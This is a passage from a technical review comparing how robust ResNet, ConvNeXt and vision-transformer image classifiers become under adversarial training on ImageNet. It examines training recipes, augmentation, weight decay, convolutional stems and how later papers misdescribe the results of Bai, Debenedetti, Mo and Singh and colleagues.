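ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were similar in size and had the same training data, training length and attack. After the swap, they also had the same activation function. Their optimizers, learning rates, schedules and augmentation differed, so the tie is between models that were each trained with their own best recipe.

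But "best" here means only the best of a few attempts. DeiT-S benefited from a warm-up designed to fix its collapse, and ResNet-50 from a new activation function. The lighter training recipe that later made a small XCiT much more robust did not exist yet, so DeiT-S may well have had room to improve.

ResNet-50 probably had room to improve too. GELU was a natural choice because DeiT-S already used it, but Xie and colleagues had found that SiLU worked best for ResNet-50. Their SiLU network scored 42.3% under PGD-200, about two points higher than DeiT-S scored under PGD-100. Small differences between the studies may explain some of that gap, since their ReLU network also scored 0.7 points higher than the one in the later comparison. DeiT-S might also do better with SiLU, which Bai and colleagues do not report trying.

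Comparing the two networks under the same recipe leads to a different conclusion. Bai and colleagues report the figures needed for this, though they do not present them as a comparison of the two networks. The table groups their PGD-100 results by recipe, in percent.

| Network | Convolutional recipe | Transformer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.26 | AdamW: collapse; heavy augmentation: unstable |
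| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.27 | no result reported |
| DeiT-S | 31.9 | 40.32 |

Under the convolutional recipe, ResNet-50 with GELU beats DeiT-S by 8.4 points in accuracy under PGD-100 and by 7.5 points in clean accuracy. With ReLU instead, ResNet-50 is about as robust as DeiT-S and has higher clean accuracy, 66.8% against 59.9%.

DeiT-S wins under the transformer recipe only because attempts to move ResNet-50 towards that recipe failed or were unstable, so the result is not a usable comparison. Bai and colleagues tested AdamW and heavy augmentation before introducing GELU, so those failures are probably evidence about the ReLU network. They report no adversarially trained ResNet-50 that combined GELU, AdamW and heavy augmentation with a warm-up, which would have been the closest match to DeiT-S.

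The study can therefore support three different conclusions, depending on ResNet-50's activation function and the training recipes. With ResNet-50's standard ReLU and a separate recipe for each network, DeiT-S leads by 8.1 points under PGD-100. If ResNet-50 uses GELU instead, the two networks tie. If both networks also use the convolutional recipe, ResNet-50 leads by 8.4 points.

The tie seems the most informative of these results for comparing convolution with attention, because both networks trained successfully and had the same activation function. The 8.4-point lead mostly reflects how poorly DeiT-S trains with SGD and light augmentation. Bai and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the learning rate when they switched DeiT-S to SGD, so it may be able to exceed 31.9% even with that optimizer.

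The two networks were also roughly tied in a separate test. Croce and Hein attacked both published networks at 4/255 on 1,000 images and measured robust accuracy of 36.7% for ResNet-50 with GELU and 35.6% for DeiT-S. The difference is 11 images, too few to suggest that either network is better against the kind of attack it was trained on. The two differ widely under other kinds of attack.

### How later papers describe the study

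Some of the confusion about this experiment began with the paper's abstract, where Bai and colleagues write that convolutional networks can be as robust as transformers "if they properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". In the section on adversarial training, however, they report that the transformer's optimizer and augmentation did not help ResNet-50. The only change that worked was switching its activation function to GELU, which many readers would count as part of the architecture.

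Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the complete DeiT-S recipe, including AdamW, the cosine schedule and heavy augmentation, and called it "fully aligned". But they trained it normally, without adversarial examples, and used it to study natural changes in images. Heavy augmentation also helped a normally trained ResNet-50 against attacks that paste small patches onto an image. A reader who combines these experiments could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the adversarially trained networks shared a recipe.

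Zhao, Proshkin and colleagues (2025), in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers*, describe the study this way, crediting it with "unifying all training hyperparameters, optimizers, and data-augmentation schedules". They write that convolutional networks match transformers under PGD and AutoAttack once they are trained with strong augmentation and AdamW. The original results contradict this. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, and the network that matched DeiT-S used SGD and no heavy augmentation.

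Zhao and colleagues use the study only as background, and their own experiments are about a different subject. But a review of transformers' trustworthiness uses similar wording.

Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, refer to matched training settings and say that convolutional networks can "match or even outperform" transformers against attacks like PGD. The results for these two models give little support to "outperform", since ResNet-50 with GELU was 0.06 points ahead of DeiT-S under PGD-5 and 0.05 points behind under PGD-100. The figures for the shared convolutional recipe would support a real lead, but Mondal and Jagtap do not mention them.

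They also describe transformers as more fragile during adversarial training and say that convolutional networks collapse less often. The results partly support this, since only DeiT-S collapsed when each network was trained with its own family's usual recipe. But ResNet-50 also failed with AdamW, and sometimes with heavy augmentation. These results suggest that the risk of collapse depends on the combination of network and recipe, and two networks are too few to show which family is more fragile in general.

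Other citations are even less accurate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) cites the study among works on whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool another, which the study did not test.

Croce and Hein give a more accurate account. They write that using GELU in a ResNet was enough to make it as robust as DeiT after adversarial training on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They specify the change that produced the tie and the threat model in which it holds, without suggesting that the two networks had the same optimizer or augmentation.

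In 2026, models are still often compared after being trained with different recipes, though some researchers state the differences openly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four published networks, all adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 with a three-step attack. It notes that the ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with SGD, while the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-L and the convolutional ConvNeXt-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. If the ViT-B/16 is more robust than the ResNet-101, its longer training could be the reason.

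## Which recipe should the two networks be given?

The tie between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S held only for the recipes that Bai and colleagues tried. The following year, Debenedetti and colleagues found a recipe specifically for adversarially training transformers. With that recipe, DeiT-S beat the same ResNet-50, and another transformer beat the ResNet-50 by more than six points.

### The light recipe

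That other transformer was XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-50. Its attention layers relate the features of the patch vectors to one another, rather than relating the patches. It uses convolutions to turn the image into patches, then 3 × 3 convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches. Because XCiT-S12 is partly a convolutional network, a win for it is weaker evidence for attention than a win for DeiT-S.

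After normal training, XCiT-S12 has 82.0% clean accuracy, compared with 76.0% for ResNet-50. Adversarial training with the standard transformer recipe reversed the order, with XCiT-S12 at 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 at 35.51%. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that the cause was the recipe, which came unchanged from normal training. It combines four heavy augmentations (MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing) with a weight decay of 0.05. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which limits overfitting.

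They estimated that searching for a better recipe on all of ImageNet would take 2,632 hours on Google's TPU chips, so they searched with a 3-million-parameter XCiT on 100 ImageNet classes, using only the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. Of the sixteen combinations of the four augmentations, random erasing alone and no heavy augmentation gave the highest robust accuracy, both 39.22%. Used alone, MixUp lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 points, RandAugment by 1.6 and CutMix by 2.9. All four together lowered robust accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by about ten.

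The resulting recipe keeps only random crops, flips and small colour changes, raises the attack radius gradually over the first ten epochs, and uses ten times the usual weight decay. Debenedetti and colleagues then trained XCiT-S12 on all of ImageNet for 110 epochs with a one-step attack, adding one change at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Recipe | Clean | AutoAttack | Gain under AutoAttack |
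|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 | |
| + gradual rise of the radius | 71.98 | 29.36 | +0.66 |
| + light augmentation only | 71.70 | 38.78 | +9.42 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 | +3.00 |

Dropping the heavy augmentation accounts for most of the 13-point gain, and clean accuracy did not fall. The changes are cumulative, so the 3.00-point gain from weight decay was measured after the heavy augmentation had been removed. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the larger weight decay helps because the augmentation is gone. Putting random erasing back into the finished recipe lowered robust accuracy to 40.60%.

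The changes that helped in the small-scale search also helped on the full dataset, but by different amounts. Raising the radius gradually added 4.4 points on 100 classes and 0.66 on the full dataset. Removing the augmentation added 3.8 points on 100 classes and 9.42 on the full dataset. A search like this can find a much better recipe, but probably not the best one for the full-size network.

### How the recipe changes the ranking

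Debenedetti and colleagues tried both recipes on three more networks. ConvNeXt-T is the convolutional network whose training had collapsed with the standard recipe. PoolFormer-M12 is built like a transformer but averages neighbouring patches instead of using attention. The table gives robust accuracy after adversarial training and, for comparison, clean accuracy after normal training, all in percent.

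| Network | Robust, standard recipe | Robust, light recipe | Normal training, standard recipe | Normal training, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08 | 34.72 | 76.84 | 75.74 |
| DeiT-S | 32.70 | 37.90 | 74.61 | 73.38 |
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70 | 41.78 | 80.53 | 78.96 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08 (collapse) | 44.44 | 79.87 | 77.70 |

The four networks rank in opposite orders under the two recipes. Part of this comes from the collapse of ConvNeXt-T, but the other three also reverse their order. The light recipe gives better results for all four in adversarial training, but in normal training it lowers their scores by 1.1 to 2.2 points. So a recipe's success in normal training is a poor guide to whether it suits adversarial training.

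DeiT-S can score below, level with or above ResNet-50, depending only on the recipe used to train DeiT-S. With the standard recipe, DeiT-S scores 2.8 points below ResNet-50's 35.51%. It matches ResNet-50 with the gradual increase in augmentation that Bai and colleagues used, and scores 2.4 points higher than ResNet-50 with the light recipe.

The two studies used different test images, which exaggerates the improvement over the earlier DeiT-S recipe. Bai and colleagues tested on all 50,000 validation images, and Debenedetti and colleagues on a standard subset of 5,000. On that subset, Singh and colleagues report robust accuracy of 36.56% for the earlier DeiT-S and 35.54% for ResNet-50. The light recipe therefore raises DeiT-S's robust accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of 2.4, but the lead of DeiT-S trained this way over ResNet-50 hardly changes.

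Debenedetti and colleagues' table doesn't really support a general advantage for transformers, although they present their results as a case for transformers and write that changing the class of architecture can bring a "drastic boost" in robustness. When all the networks use light augmentation and the same attack, the most robust is ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention. It beats XCiT-S12 by 2.7 points and DeiT-S by 6.5, even though they developed the recipe on an XCiT and did not adjust it for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt-T is slightly larger than the other two, with 29 million parameters, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points.

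### The ResNet-50 that kept its old recipe

XCiT-S12's lead over ResNet-50 comes from a less even comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues took ResNet-50's 35.51% from the earlier paper. They reproduced that result when they retrained ResNet-50 to check their code, but they used the earlier recipe again. They report no ResNet-50 trained with the light recipe.

The paper's description of its starting point is also confusing. It presents ResNet-50 as a network for which the standard recipe "largely succeeds", in contrast to XCiT, but a footnote explains that this ResNet-50 had no heavy augmentation. The comparison of 28.70% with 35.51% is therefore between a transformer trained with heavy augmentation and a convolutional network trained without it. XCiT-S12 leads by 38.78% to 35.51% when it also has light augmentation, before the change in weight decay. That is probably the fairest comparison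 of the two in the study, although they still differ in optimizer and schedule.

The full light recipe seems unlikely to give ResNet-50 a 13-point gain. ResNet-50 already had light augmentation, the source of most of XCiT's improvement, and Debenedetti and colleagues cite earlier work that found no benefit for ResNets from gradually making the attack harder. But ResNet-50 needs only 2.4 points to match DeiT-S, and replacing GELU with SiLU, the activation function that worked best for Xie and colleagues, might provide most of that. Matching XCiT-S12 would take 6.3 points, which looks much harder.

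One result suggests that the ResNet-50 recipe could have been improved. At a radius of 8/255, Debenedetti and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with GELU using the earlier recipe and got 17.14% robust accuracy, compared with 19.72% for a published ResNet-50 with ReLU, even though GELU had added nine points at 4/255. XCiT-S12 also had trouble at the larger radius, so they changed its training attack from one step to two, and it reached 25.00%. They report no similar fix for the GELU ResNet-50, and used the published ReLU network in their later experiments.

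They also trained networks against ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 3, this time including their own ResNet-50, which reached 35.60% with the earlier recipe. DeiT-S scored below that with the standard recipe, at 31.10%, and just above it with the light one, at 36.20%. XCiT-S12 improved from 29.38% with the standard recipe to 39.94% with the light one. ConvNeXt-T collapsed again with the standard recipe but reached 41.44% with the light one, the highest of all. The reversal between ResNet-50 and the transformers therefore also occurs with ℓ2 training, but here too ResNet-50 was not trained with the new recipe.

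### A different recipe on smaller datasets

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) recommended a quite different recipe: SGD with a stepped learning rate, gradient clipping, MixUp and CutMix. They trained on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), for 40 epochs with a ten-step attack and a radius of 8/255. They started every network from weights pretrained on ImageNet without adversarial training. They considered this pretraining necessary for transformers.

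Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here set to 1. Without it, the gradients of the transformer ViT-B exploded at the start of training, and both ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. With clipping, they reached 48.33% and 47.26% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Clipping changed ResNet-50's robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

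The preference for SGD seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, whose DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD-100 when they gave it the convolutional recipe. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues got 49.06% from ViT-B with SGD and 46.16% with AdamW on a cyclic schedule, but on Imagenette the gap was only 0.2 points. Clipping may partly explain why SGD worked for Mo and colleagues, but it doesn't even out the differences between layers that Bai and colleagues blamed for SGD's failure, so the pretrained weights may matter as much. Mo and colleagues' SGD runs also included MixUp and CutMix, which the convolutional recipe lacks.

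Mo and colleagues found that RandAugment made ViT-B less robust, which agrees with Debenedetti and colleagues' findings, but the two groups disagree about MixUp and CutMix. Mo and colleagues' results before and after adding MixUp and CutMix imply gains for ViT-B of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on Imagenette.

Some of their advice does not carry over to ImageNet. They found that training for 80 epochs instead of 40 did not help and possibly hurt, but Singh and colleagues found that going from 50 to 300 epochs on the full dataset added 4.8 points to the robust accuracy of a ViT-S, the same architecture as DeiT-S.

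Mo and colleagues then compared transformers with convolutional networks. Their main transformer was Swin, which uses local attention windows and merges patches as the image passes through it. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.02 | 61.00 |
| Swin-Ti | 43.98 | 71.80 |
| DeiT-S | 47.40 | 63.40 |
| ViT-S | 46.37 | 62.80 |
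| WideResNet-50-2 | 51.33 | 62.00 |
| Swin-S | 44.88 | 73.80 |

ResNet-50 beats Swin-Ti by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 but loses to it by 10.8 on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues suggest that image resolution is the reason. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and has 49 times fewer pixels than the usual 224-pixel ImageNet input. Swin's design suits detailed images that contain objects of several sizes, and such a small image has little of that structure. The networks also need changes to accept the smaller images. For example, ViT-B had to use patches 4 pixels wide instead of 16.

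This is plausible, but the datasets differ in more than resolution. Imagenette's ten classes come from ImageNet, so every pretrained network had already learned to recognize them, while CIFAR-10 required the networks to learn new classes as well as adapt to a new image size. A network that had learned more from ImageNet would therefore have a larger advantage on Imagenette. Shrinking the Imagenette pictures to 32 pixels and repeating the comparison would separate the two explanations, but Mo and colleagues do not report doing this.

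The large swings are also specific to Swin. DeiT-S is only 1.6 points behind ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points ahead on Imagenette. DeiT-S shifts in the same direction as Swin, so resolution may affect transformers in general, but most of Swin's lead on Imagenette must come from something that DeiT-S lacks.

The two families again had different recipes. The transformers used the new one, and the convolutional networks used what Mo and colleagues call the default setting. Both recipes used SGD, 40 epochs and pretrained weights. They differed mainly in clipping, which hardly affects ResNet-50, and in MixUp and CutMix. Those two augmentations added only 0.6 points for the larger Swin-B on Imagenette, so the difference in recipes probably explains little of Swin-Ti's 10.8-point lead there.

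Their comparison on the full ImageNet is much weaker. They report 38.61% for Swin-B and 38.14% for a WideResNet-50-2 that another group had trained. But Swin-B's score relied on two extra techniques they had designed for transformers. With the basic recipe alone, it reached 37.91%, slightly below the convolutional network. Swin-B had only ten epochs of adversarial training, so neither of its scores shows how well it could do with longer training.

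### Why the best recipe depends on the network

Adversarial training already regularizes a network to some extent. A linear classifier shows how. Suppose it has weights w and the correct label y is +1 or −1. It is right when y w·x is positive, and the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of ε lowers that quantity by a fixed amount:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

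Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Large weights therefore reduce the classifier's accuracy under attack, and adversarial training discourages them, much as weight decay does. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but Debenedetti and colleagues explain their results similarly. In their account, the attack already makes training much harder, so adding heavy augmentation uses up the network's capacity without improving its performance on new images enough to compensate.

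Networks differ in how much additional regularization they tolerate, and in which kind. Under heavy augmentation, ConvNeXt-T collapses, XCiT-S12 loses about nine points and PoolFormer-M12 is barely affected. With a weight decay of 0.5, however, PoolFormer-M12 collapses and ConvNeXt-T does well. So no single combination of augmentation and weight decay is likely to be fair to every network.

Some failures depend more on the first few epochs than on the total amount of regularization. DeiT-S collapsed when Bai and colleagues first trained it with heavy augmentation, but it reached 32.70% when Debenedetti and colleagues trained it similarly. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that their slower start made the difference, because they raised the learning rate over ten epochs instead of five. A gentler start also helped ConViT-S, a transformer with a built-in bias towards local patterns. Its robust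 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 30.60% to 48.71% when Mo and colleagues randomly blocked gradients through its attention layers early in training and gradually stopped doing so.

The starting weights may therefore explain much of the disagreement about MixUp and CutMix. Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights, whereas Mo and colleagues started from networks already trained to classify images. Singh and colleagues also used pretrained weights, and in their 50-epoch runs on ImageNet, heavy augmentation added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-T but only 0.1 for ViT-S. Dataset size could matter too, since networks overfit more easily on fewer images. But Debenedetti and colleagues found light augmentation best even on their 100-class subset, which is evidence against size being the main explanation.

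The recipe also affects how well the training attack works. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss after a k-step attack with the loss after a 200-step attack, which they treated as the strongest possible:

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

A value near zero means that the short attack is almost as strong as the long one. With the light recipe, a one-step attack on XCiT-S12 came closer to full strength throughout training than it did on ResNet-50. With heavy augmentation, one-step attacks on the same XCiT-S12 were very ineffective, so the network trained on examples far from the worst case. ConvNeXt-T behaved like XCiT-S12 when both used the light recipe, so the effect doesn't require attention. The measurements fit the idea that stronger training examples produce more robust networks, but they don't prove it, because the recipe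 also changes the weights in other ways.

These explanations are still mostly informed guesses. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2026, similarly describes the comparisons by Bai and colleagues and by Mo and colleagues as largely empirical, with no analysis of how the networks learn.

### Should the recipes agree?

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to making training as similar as possible when this weakens one of the families. Their main example is Bai and colleagues' normally trained DeiT-S, which reached 76.8% clean accuracy with a shortened recipe, compared with 79.8% with the original. They argue that people choosing a network want to know how good each can be, which can't be learned from a weakened DeiT-S. In their own tests, they used each family's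 standard recipe and found no clear winner. Those tests covered natural changes in images and the reliability of the networks' confidence, but not adversarial attacks.

The objection is sound, but using the standard recipes unchanged would not work for adversarial training, where they hurt XCiT-S12's performance and made ConvNeXt-T collapse. Finding each network's best recipe requires a new search that uses adversarial training.

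The search creates the opposite problem if only one family benefits from it. Wightman and colleagues point out that most papers compare a new network with published results for older ones, which may have been trained with weaker recipes. They recommend putting reasonable effort into tuning the baseline too. Debenedetti and colleagues gave XCiT 32 trial runs and ResNet-50 none. That is enough to show that the standard recipe had held transformers back, but not that transformers are better than ResNets.

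Equal tuning effort is hard to define. Giving both networks 32 trial runs would be a clear improvement, but researchers had been tuning ResNets for years before the first vision transformer, so they would still start with more knowledge of how to train ResNets. A search could also miss the best recipe, however many runs it includes, if it never tries AdamW for ResNet-50 or SGD with clipping for DeiT-S. A study can at least report the number of runs and the settings tried for each network, so that readers can see whether one had an advantage.

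*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) comes closer to tuning both kinds of network. It tunes the training settings separately for each of 1,440 configurations, which combine 40 pretrained networks, two training losses, three fine-tuning methods and six datasets. The paper criticizes earlier benchmarks, including *RobustART*, for using a single group of settings throughout. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often performed best, despite the growing interest in attention-based networks.

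This is evidence that careful tuning does not automatically favour transformers. It applies most directly to adapting an existing network to a small dataset, because every network in the study started from pretrained weights. Those weights came from different datasets and training methods, so tuning the later stage could not remove every advantage a network had gained from pretraining.

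## What do matched tests of newer networks show?

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so comparing it with a vision transformer partly means comparing older design choices with newer ones. ConvNeXt is a fairer comparison because its designers borrowed many choices from transformers but left out attention. It had already beaten DeiT-S and XCiT-S12 under Debenedetti and colleagues' light recipe. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S (the DeiT-S architecture) with four shared recipes, then repeated all the runs with different first layers in both networks. Their experiments took about 20,000 A100 GPU hours.

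### Four shared recipes

All four recipes use AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.001, a cosine schedule and a two-step training attack at 4/255. Each recipe after the first keeps the previous settings and adds one change:

- Basic: random starting weights, random crops as the only augmentation, and 50 epochs.
- Pretrained start: starting weights from a network normally trained on ImageNet.
- Heavy augmentation: RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing.
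- Long training: 300 epochs instead of 50.

The different first layers are a convolutional stem. A standard ViT-S turns each patch of 16 × 16 pixels into a vector in a single step, and ConvNeXt-T does the same with patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The stem instead shrinks the image gradually to the same grid, using four layers of small overlapping convolutions in ViT-S and two in ConvNeXt-T.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on the standard 5,000 test images, in percent. A positive gap means that ConvNeXt-T leads.

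| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Gap | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S with stem | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.1 | 31.8 | +5.3 | 37.6 | 34.4 | +3.2 |
| + pretrained start | 41.6 | 39.1 | +2.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | −2.1 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 39.2 | +7.3 | 47.5 | 44.0 | +3.5 |
| + long training | 48.6 | 44.0 | +4.6 | 49.5 | 48.1 | +1.4 |

Without stems, ConvNeXt-T leads under every recipe, but its lead is almost three times as large under one recipe as under another. With stems, the winner depends on the recipe. ViT-S wins when both networks start pretrained and train with only random crops. Adding heavy augmentation raises ConvNeXt-T's score by 5.3 points and lowers ViT-S's by 0.3, which puts ConvNeXt-T back in front.

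The last row is the most useful because all four versions do best with long training. Its gaps of 4.6 and 1.4 points therefore apply both when the versions share a recipe and when each uses the best of the four recipes tried. A better recipe may still exist for ViT-S. In the 50-epoch runs, ViT-S with a stem did slightly better without heavy augmentation, and Singh and colleagues report no 300-epoch run without heavy augmentation.

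Long training also helped ViT-S about twice as much as ConvNeXt-T, so short runs favor ConvNeXt-T. Even longer training might narrow the gap further, although 300 epochs with two attack steps already requires 900 passes through the network for every training image.

After long training, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, both with stems, were within 0.2 points of each other on unmodified images, so ConvNeXt-T did not gain its lead by giving up clean accuracy. It also led at a larger radius. After Singh and colleagues trained both networks for another 25 epochs at 8/255, ConvNeXt-T scored 29.6% at that radius and ViT-S scored 28.2%.

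### What the stem contributes

The stem adds between 2.6 and 5.2 points to ViT-S, depending on the recipe, but at most 1.0 to ConvNeXt-T. ViT-S probably gains more because its standard first layer is much cruder, compressing 256 pixels into one vector in a single step. The stem also increases the number of operations per image by 8.1% for ViT-S and 2.9% for ConvNeXt-T.

Part of the improvement could come from extra training that only the versions with stems received. Nobody had published pretrained weights for these versions, so Singh and colleagues attached an untrained stem to a pretrained network and trained the combination normally for 100 epochs before adversarial training.

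They also ran tests without the additional normal training, using heavy augmentation and 50 epochs. ViT-S reached 39.2% without a stem, 43.3% with one, and 44.0% with both the stem and the additional training, so most of its gain comes from the stem. ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% in its standard version, 46.2% with the stem alone, and 47.5% with both, so its small gain seems to come from the additional training.

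The researchers tried five stem designs for each network, so the search was fairly even. For ViT-S, they kept the design with the highest robust accuracy. For ConvNeXt-T, they chose one that did better against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, although other designs scored up to 1.4 points higher in these tests. This choice probably put ConvNeXt-T at little disadvantage, because they found that the designs' ℓ∞ results became very similar once the networks started from well-trained weights.

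A ViT-S with four convolutional layers at the front is a hybrid, like XCiT. The 1.4-point gap is the relevant one for someone choosing a network, because those layers add little computation and there is little reason to leave them out. The 4.6-point gap compares ConvNeXt-T with a more purely attention-based network, but even this gap doesn't show that convolution is more robust than attention, because the two networks also have different layouts.

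### Convolution in a transformer's layout

ConvNeXt-T shrinks its internal grid in stages, as ResNet-50 does (a hierarchical layout), while ViT-S keeps the same 14 × 14 grid in every block (an isotropic layout).

Singh and colleagues also applied the same recipes to Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, a variant by ConvNeXt's designers. Like ViT-S, it cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks, but it uses depthwise convolution in place of self-attention. A depthwise convolution applies a separate filter to each channel, so it mixes information between neighbouring positions but not between channels. Its 7 × 7 filters cover at most a quarter of the 14 × 14 grid of patches in one block, while self-attention covers all of it. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has 22.3 million parameters, close to ViT-S's 22.1 million.

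This is the closest these studies come to a direct test of convolution against attention. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, and a positive gap means the convolutional network scored higher.

| Recipe | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Gap to ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | Gap to ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 31.7 | −0.1 | 33.5 | −0.9 |
| + pretrained start | 38.9 | −0.2 | 41.8 | −2.5 |
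| + heavy augmentation | 38.5 | −0.7 | 42.1 | −1.9 |
| + long training | 44.2 | +0.2 | 45.9 | −2.2 |

Without stems, replacing attention with convolution changes robust accuracy by no more than 0.7 points under any recipe. Changing the layout has a much larger effect. ConvNeXt-T, which also uses depthwise convolution, beats its isotropic relative by 5.4, 2.7, 8.0 and 4.4 points as the recipe grows stronger. It beats ViT-S by almost the same margins, so its lead over ViT-S seems to come mostly from its layout.

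Networks with the same layout also responded similarly to the training recipe. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has no attention, gained nothing from heavy augmentation and 5.7 points from long training, much like ViT-S and unlike ConvNeXt-T. A network can therefore be slow to benefit from augmentation without having attention, though Singh and colleagues could easily have concluded that attention was the cause if they had tested only ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S.

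However, "layout" covers several things, including the size of the first patches, the shrinking grid and the number of channels at each stage. Singh and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. ConvNeXt-T also has 28% more parameters than Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, although the two need about the same amount of computation.

When both networks begin with the same stem of four convolutional layers, ViT-S is more robust than the convolutional network under all four recipes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. This is some evidence that attention after the stem gives more robustness than convolution does. The advantage is smaller than the effect of layout, and it is absent without the stem.

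The near-tie without stems also depends on the size of the test images. Singh and colleagues trained every network on images 224 pixels wide, then tested each at several larger sizes without retraining and reported its best result. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S rose by 2.2 points to 46.4%, while ViT-S rose by only 0.2 points to 44.2%. With stems, ViT-S still led, 49.3% to 48.1%.

A vision transformer stores a learned vector for each position in its grid, and Singh and colleagues had to interpolate these vectors to fit the larger images. This interpolation could have held ViT-S back, but the version with a stem needed it too and gained 1.2 points.

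### Differences the shared recipes left

Singh and colleagues chose the same peak learning rate for every network, close to the values used for normal training in the original ConvNeXt and DeiT papers. They do not report tuning it separately for each network's adversarial training, so the rate may have suited one of the two less well.

They did test weight decay, and the results show that a different shared value could have changed the winner. Reducing weight decay from the 0.05 in their recipes to 0.005 made almost no difference. Raising it to 0.5, the value in Debenedetti and colleagues' light recipe, lowered ViT-S with a stem from 44.0% to 37.2% and ConvNeXt-T with a stem from 47.5% to 27.5%. At that setting, the transformer would have won by 9.7 points.

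Yet ConvNeXt-T did well with the same value under the light recipe, which used light augmentation and random starting weights, so a setting that works well in one recipe can ruin the results of another.

The pretrained starting weights came from public collections, and their creators had trained the networks in different ways. After the extra normal training, the three small networks with stems began adversarial training with clean accuracies ranging from 79.2% to 80.9%. These differences can't fully explain ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S, because ConvNeXt-T also led under the basic recipe, where both started from random weights. Its lead there was 5.3 points without stems and 3.2 with them.

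ConvNeXt-T is also larger than ViT-S, with 28.6 million parameters against 22.1 million. A larger transformer, ViT-M, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It has 38.8 million parameters and reached 47.2% after 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, compared with 39.2% for ViT-S. A straight line between these two results puts a transformer of ConvNeXt-T's size at about 42%, still four points below ConvNeXt-T's 46.5%. This estimate is crude, partly because ViT-M started from weights trained with a newer recipe. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S need nearly the same computation per image, 4.5 billion and 4.6 billion operations, so comparing them by computation requires no adjustment.

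### Larger versions of both networks

Singh and colleagues also trained medium and large versions, all from pretrained weights and with heavy augmentation. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of these and the small networks.

| Size and epochs | ConvNeXt | ViT | Gap | ConvNeXt with stem | ViT with stem | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 50 | 46.5 | 39.2 | +7.3 | 47.5 | 44.0 | +3.5 |
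| Medium, 50 | 52.3 | 47.2 | +5.1 | 52.4 | 48.8 | +3.6 |
| Large, 50 | 54.3 | 50.0 | +4.3 | 54.4 | 52.6 | +1.8 |
| Small, 300 | 48.6 | 44.0 | +4.6 | 49.5 | 48.1 | +1.4 |
| Large, 250 | not trained | not trained | | 56.1 | 54.7 | +1.5 |

The large pair is the best matched in size, with 88.6 million parameters in ConvNeXt-B and 86.6 million in ViT-B. ConvNeXt-B needs about an eighth less computation, and the batch sizes differed slightly, at 756 images for ConvNeXt-B and 864 for ViT-B. ConvNeXt-B leads by 4.3 points without stems and by 1.8 with them, so ConvNeXt can lead even when the two networks are close in size. The medium pair is less evenly matched, with 50.1 million parameters in ConvNeXt-S and 38.8 million in ViT-M.

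With stems and long training, the lead is about 1.5 points for both the small and the large networks. ViT-B has slightly higher clean accuracy, 76.3% against 75.9%. Testing the large networks on images 256 pixels wide raises the robust accuracy of both by just over a point and leaves the gap at 1.5 points.

Across all sizes, ConvNeXt is ahead in 12 of the 13 pairs that Singh and colleagues trained alike. They still conclude that "there is no clear winner between ViT and ConvNeXt", because ViT with a stem does better against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Their results favour ConvNeXt against the ℓ∞ attacks that were used in training.

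### ConvNeXt against Swin

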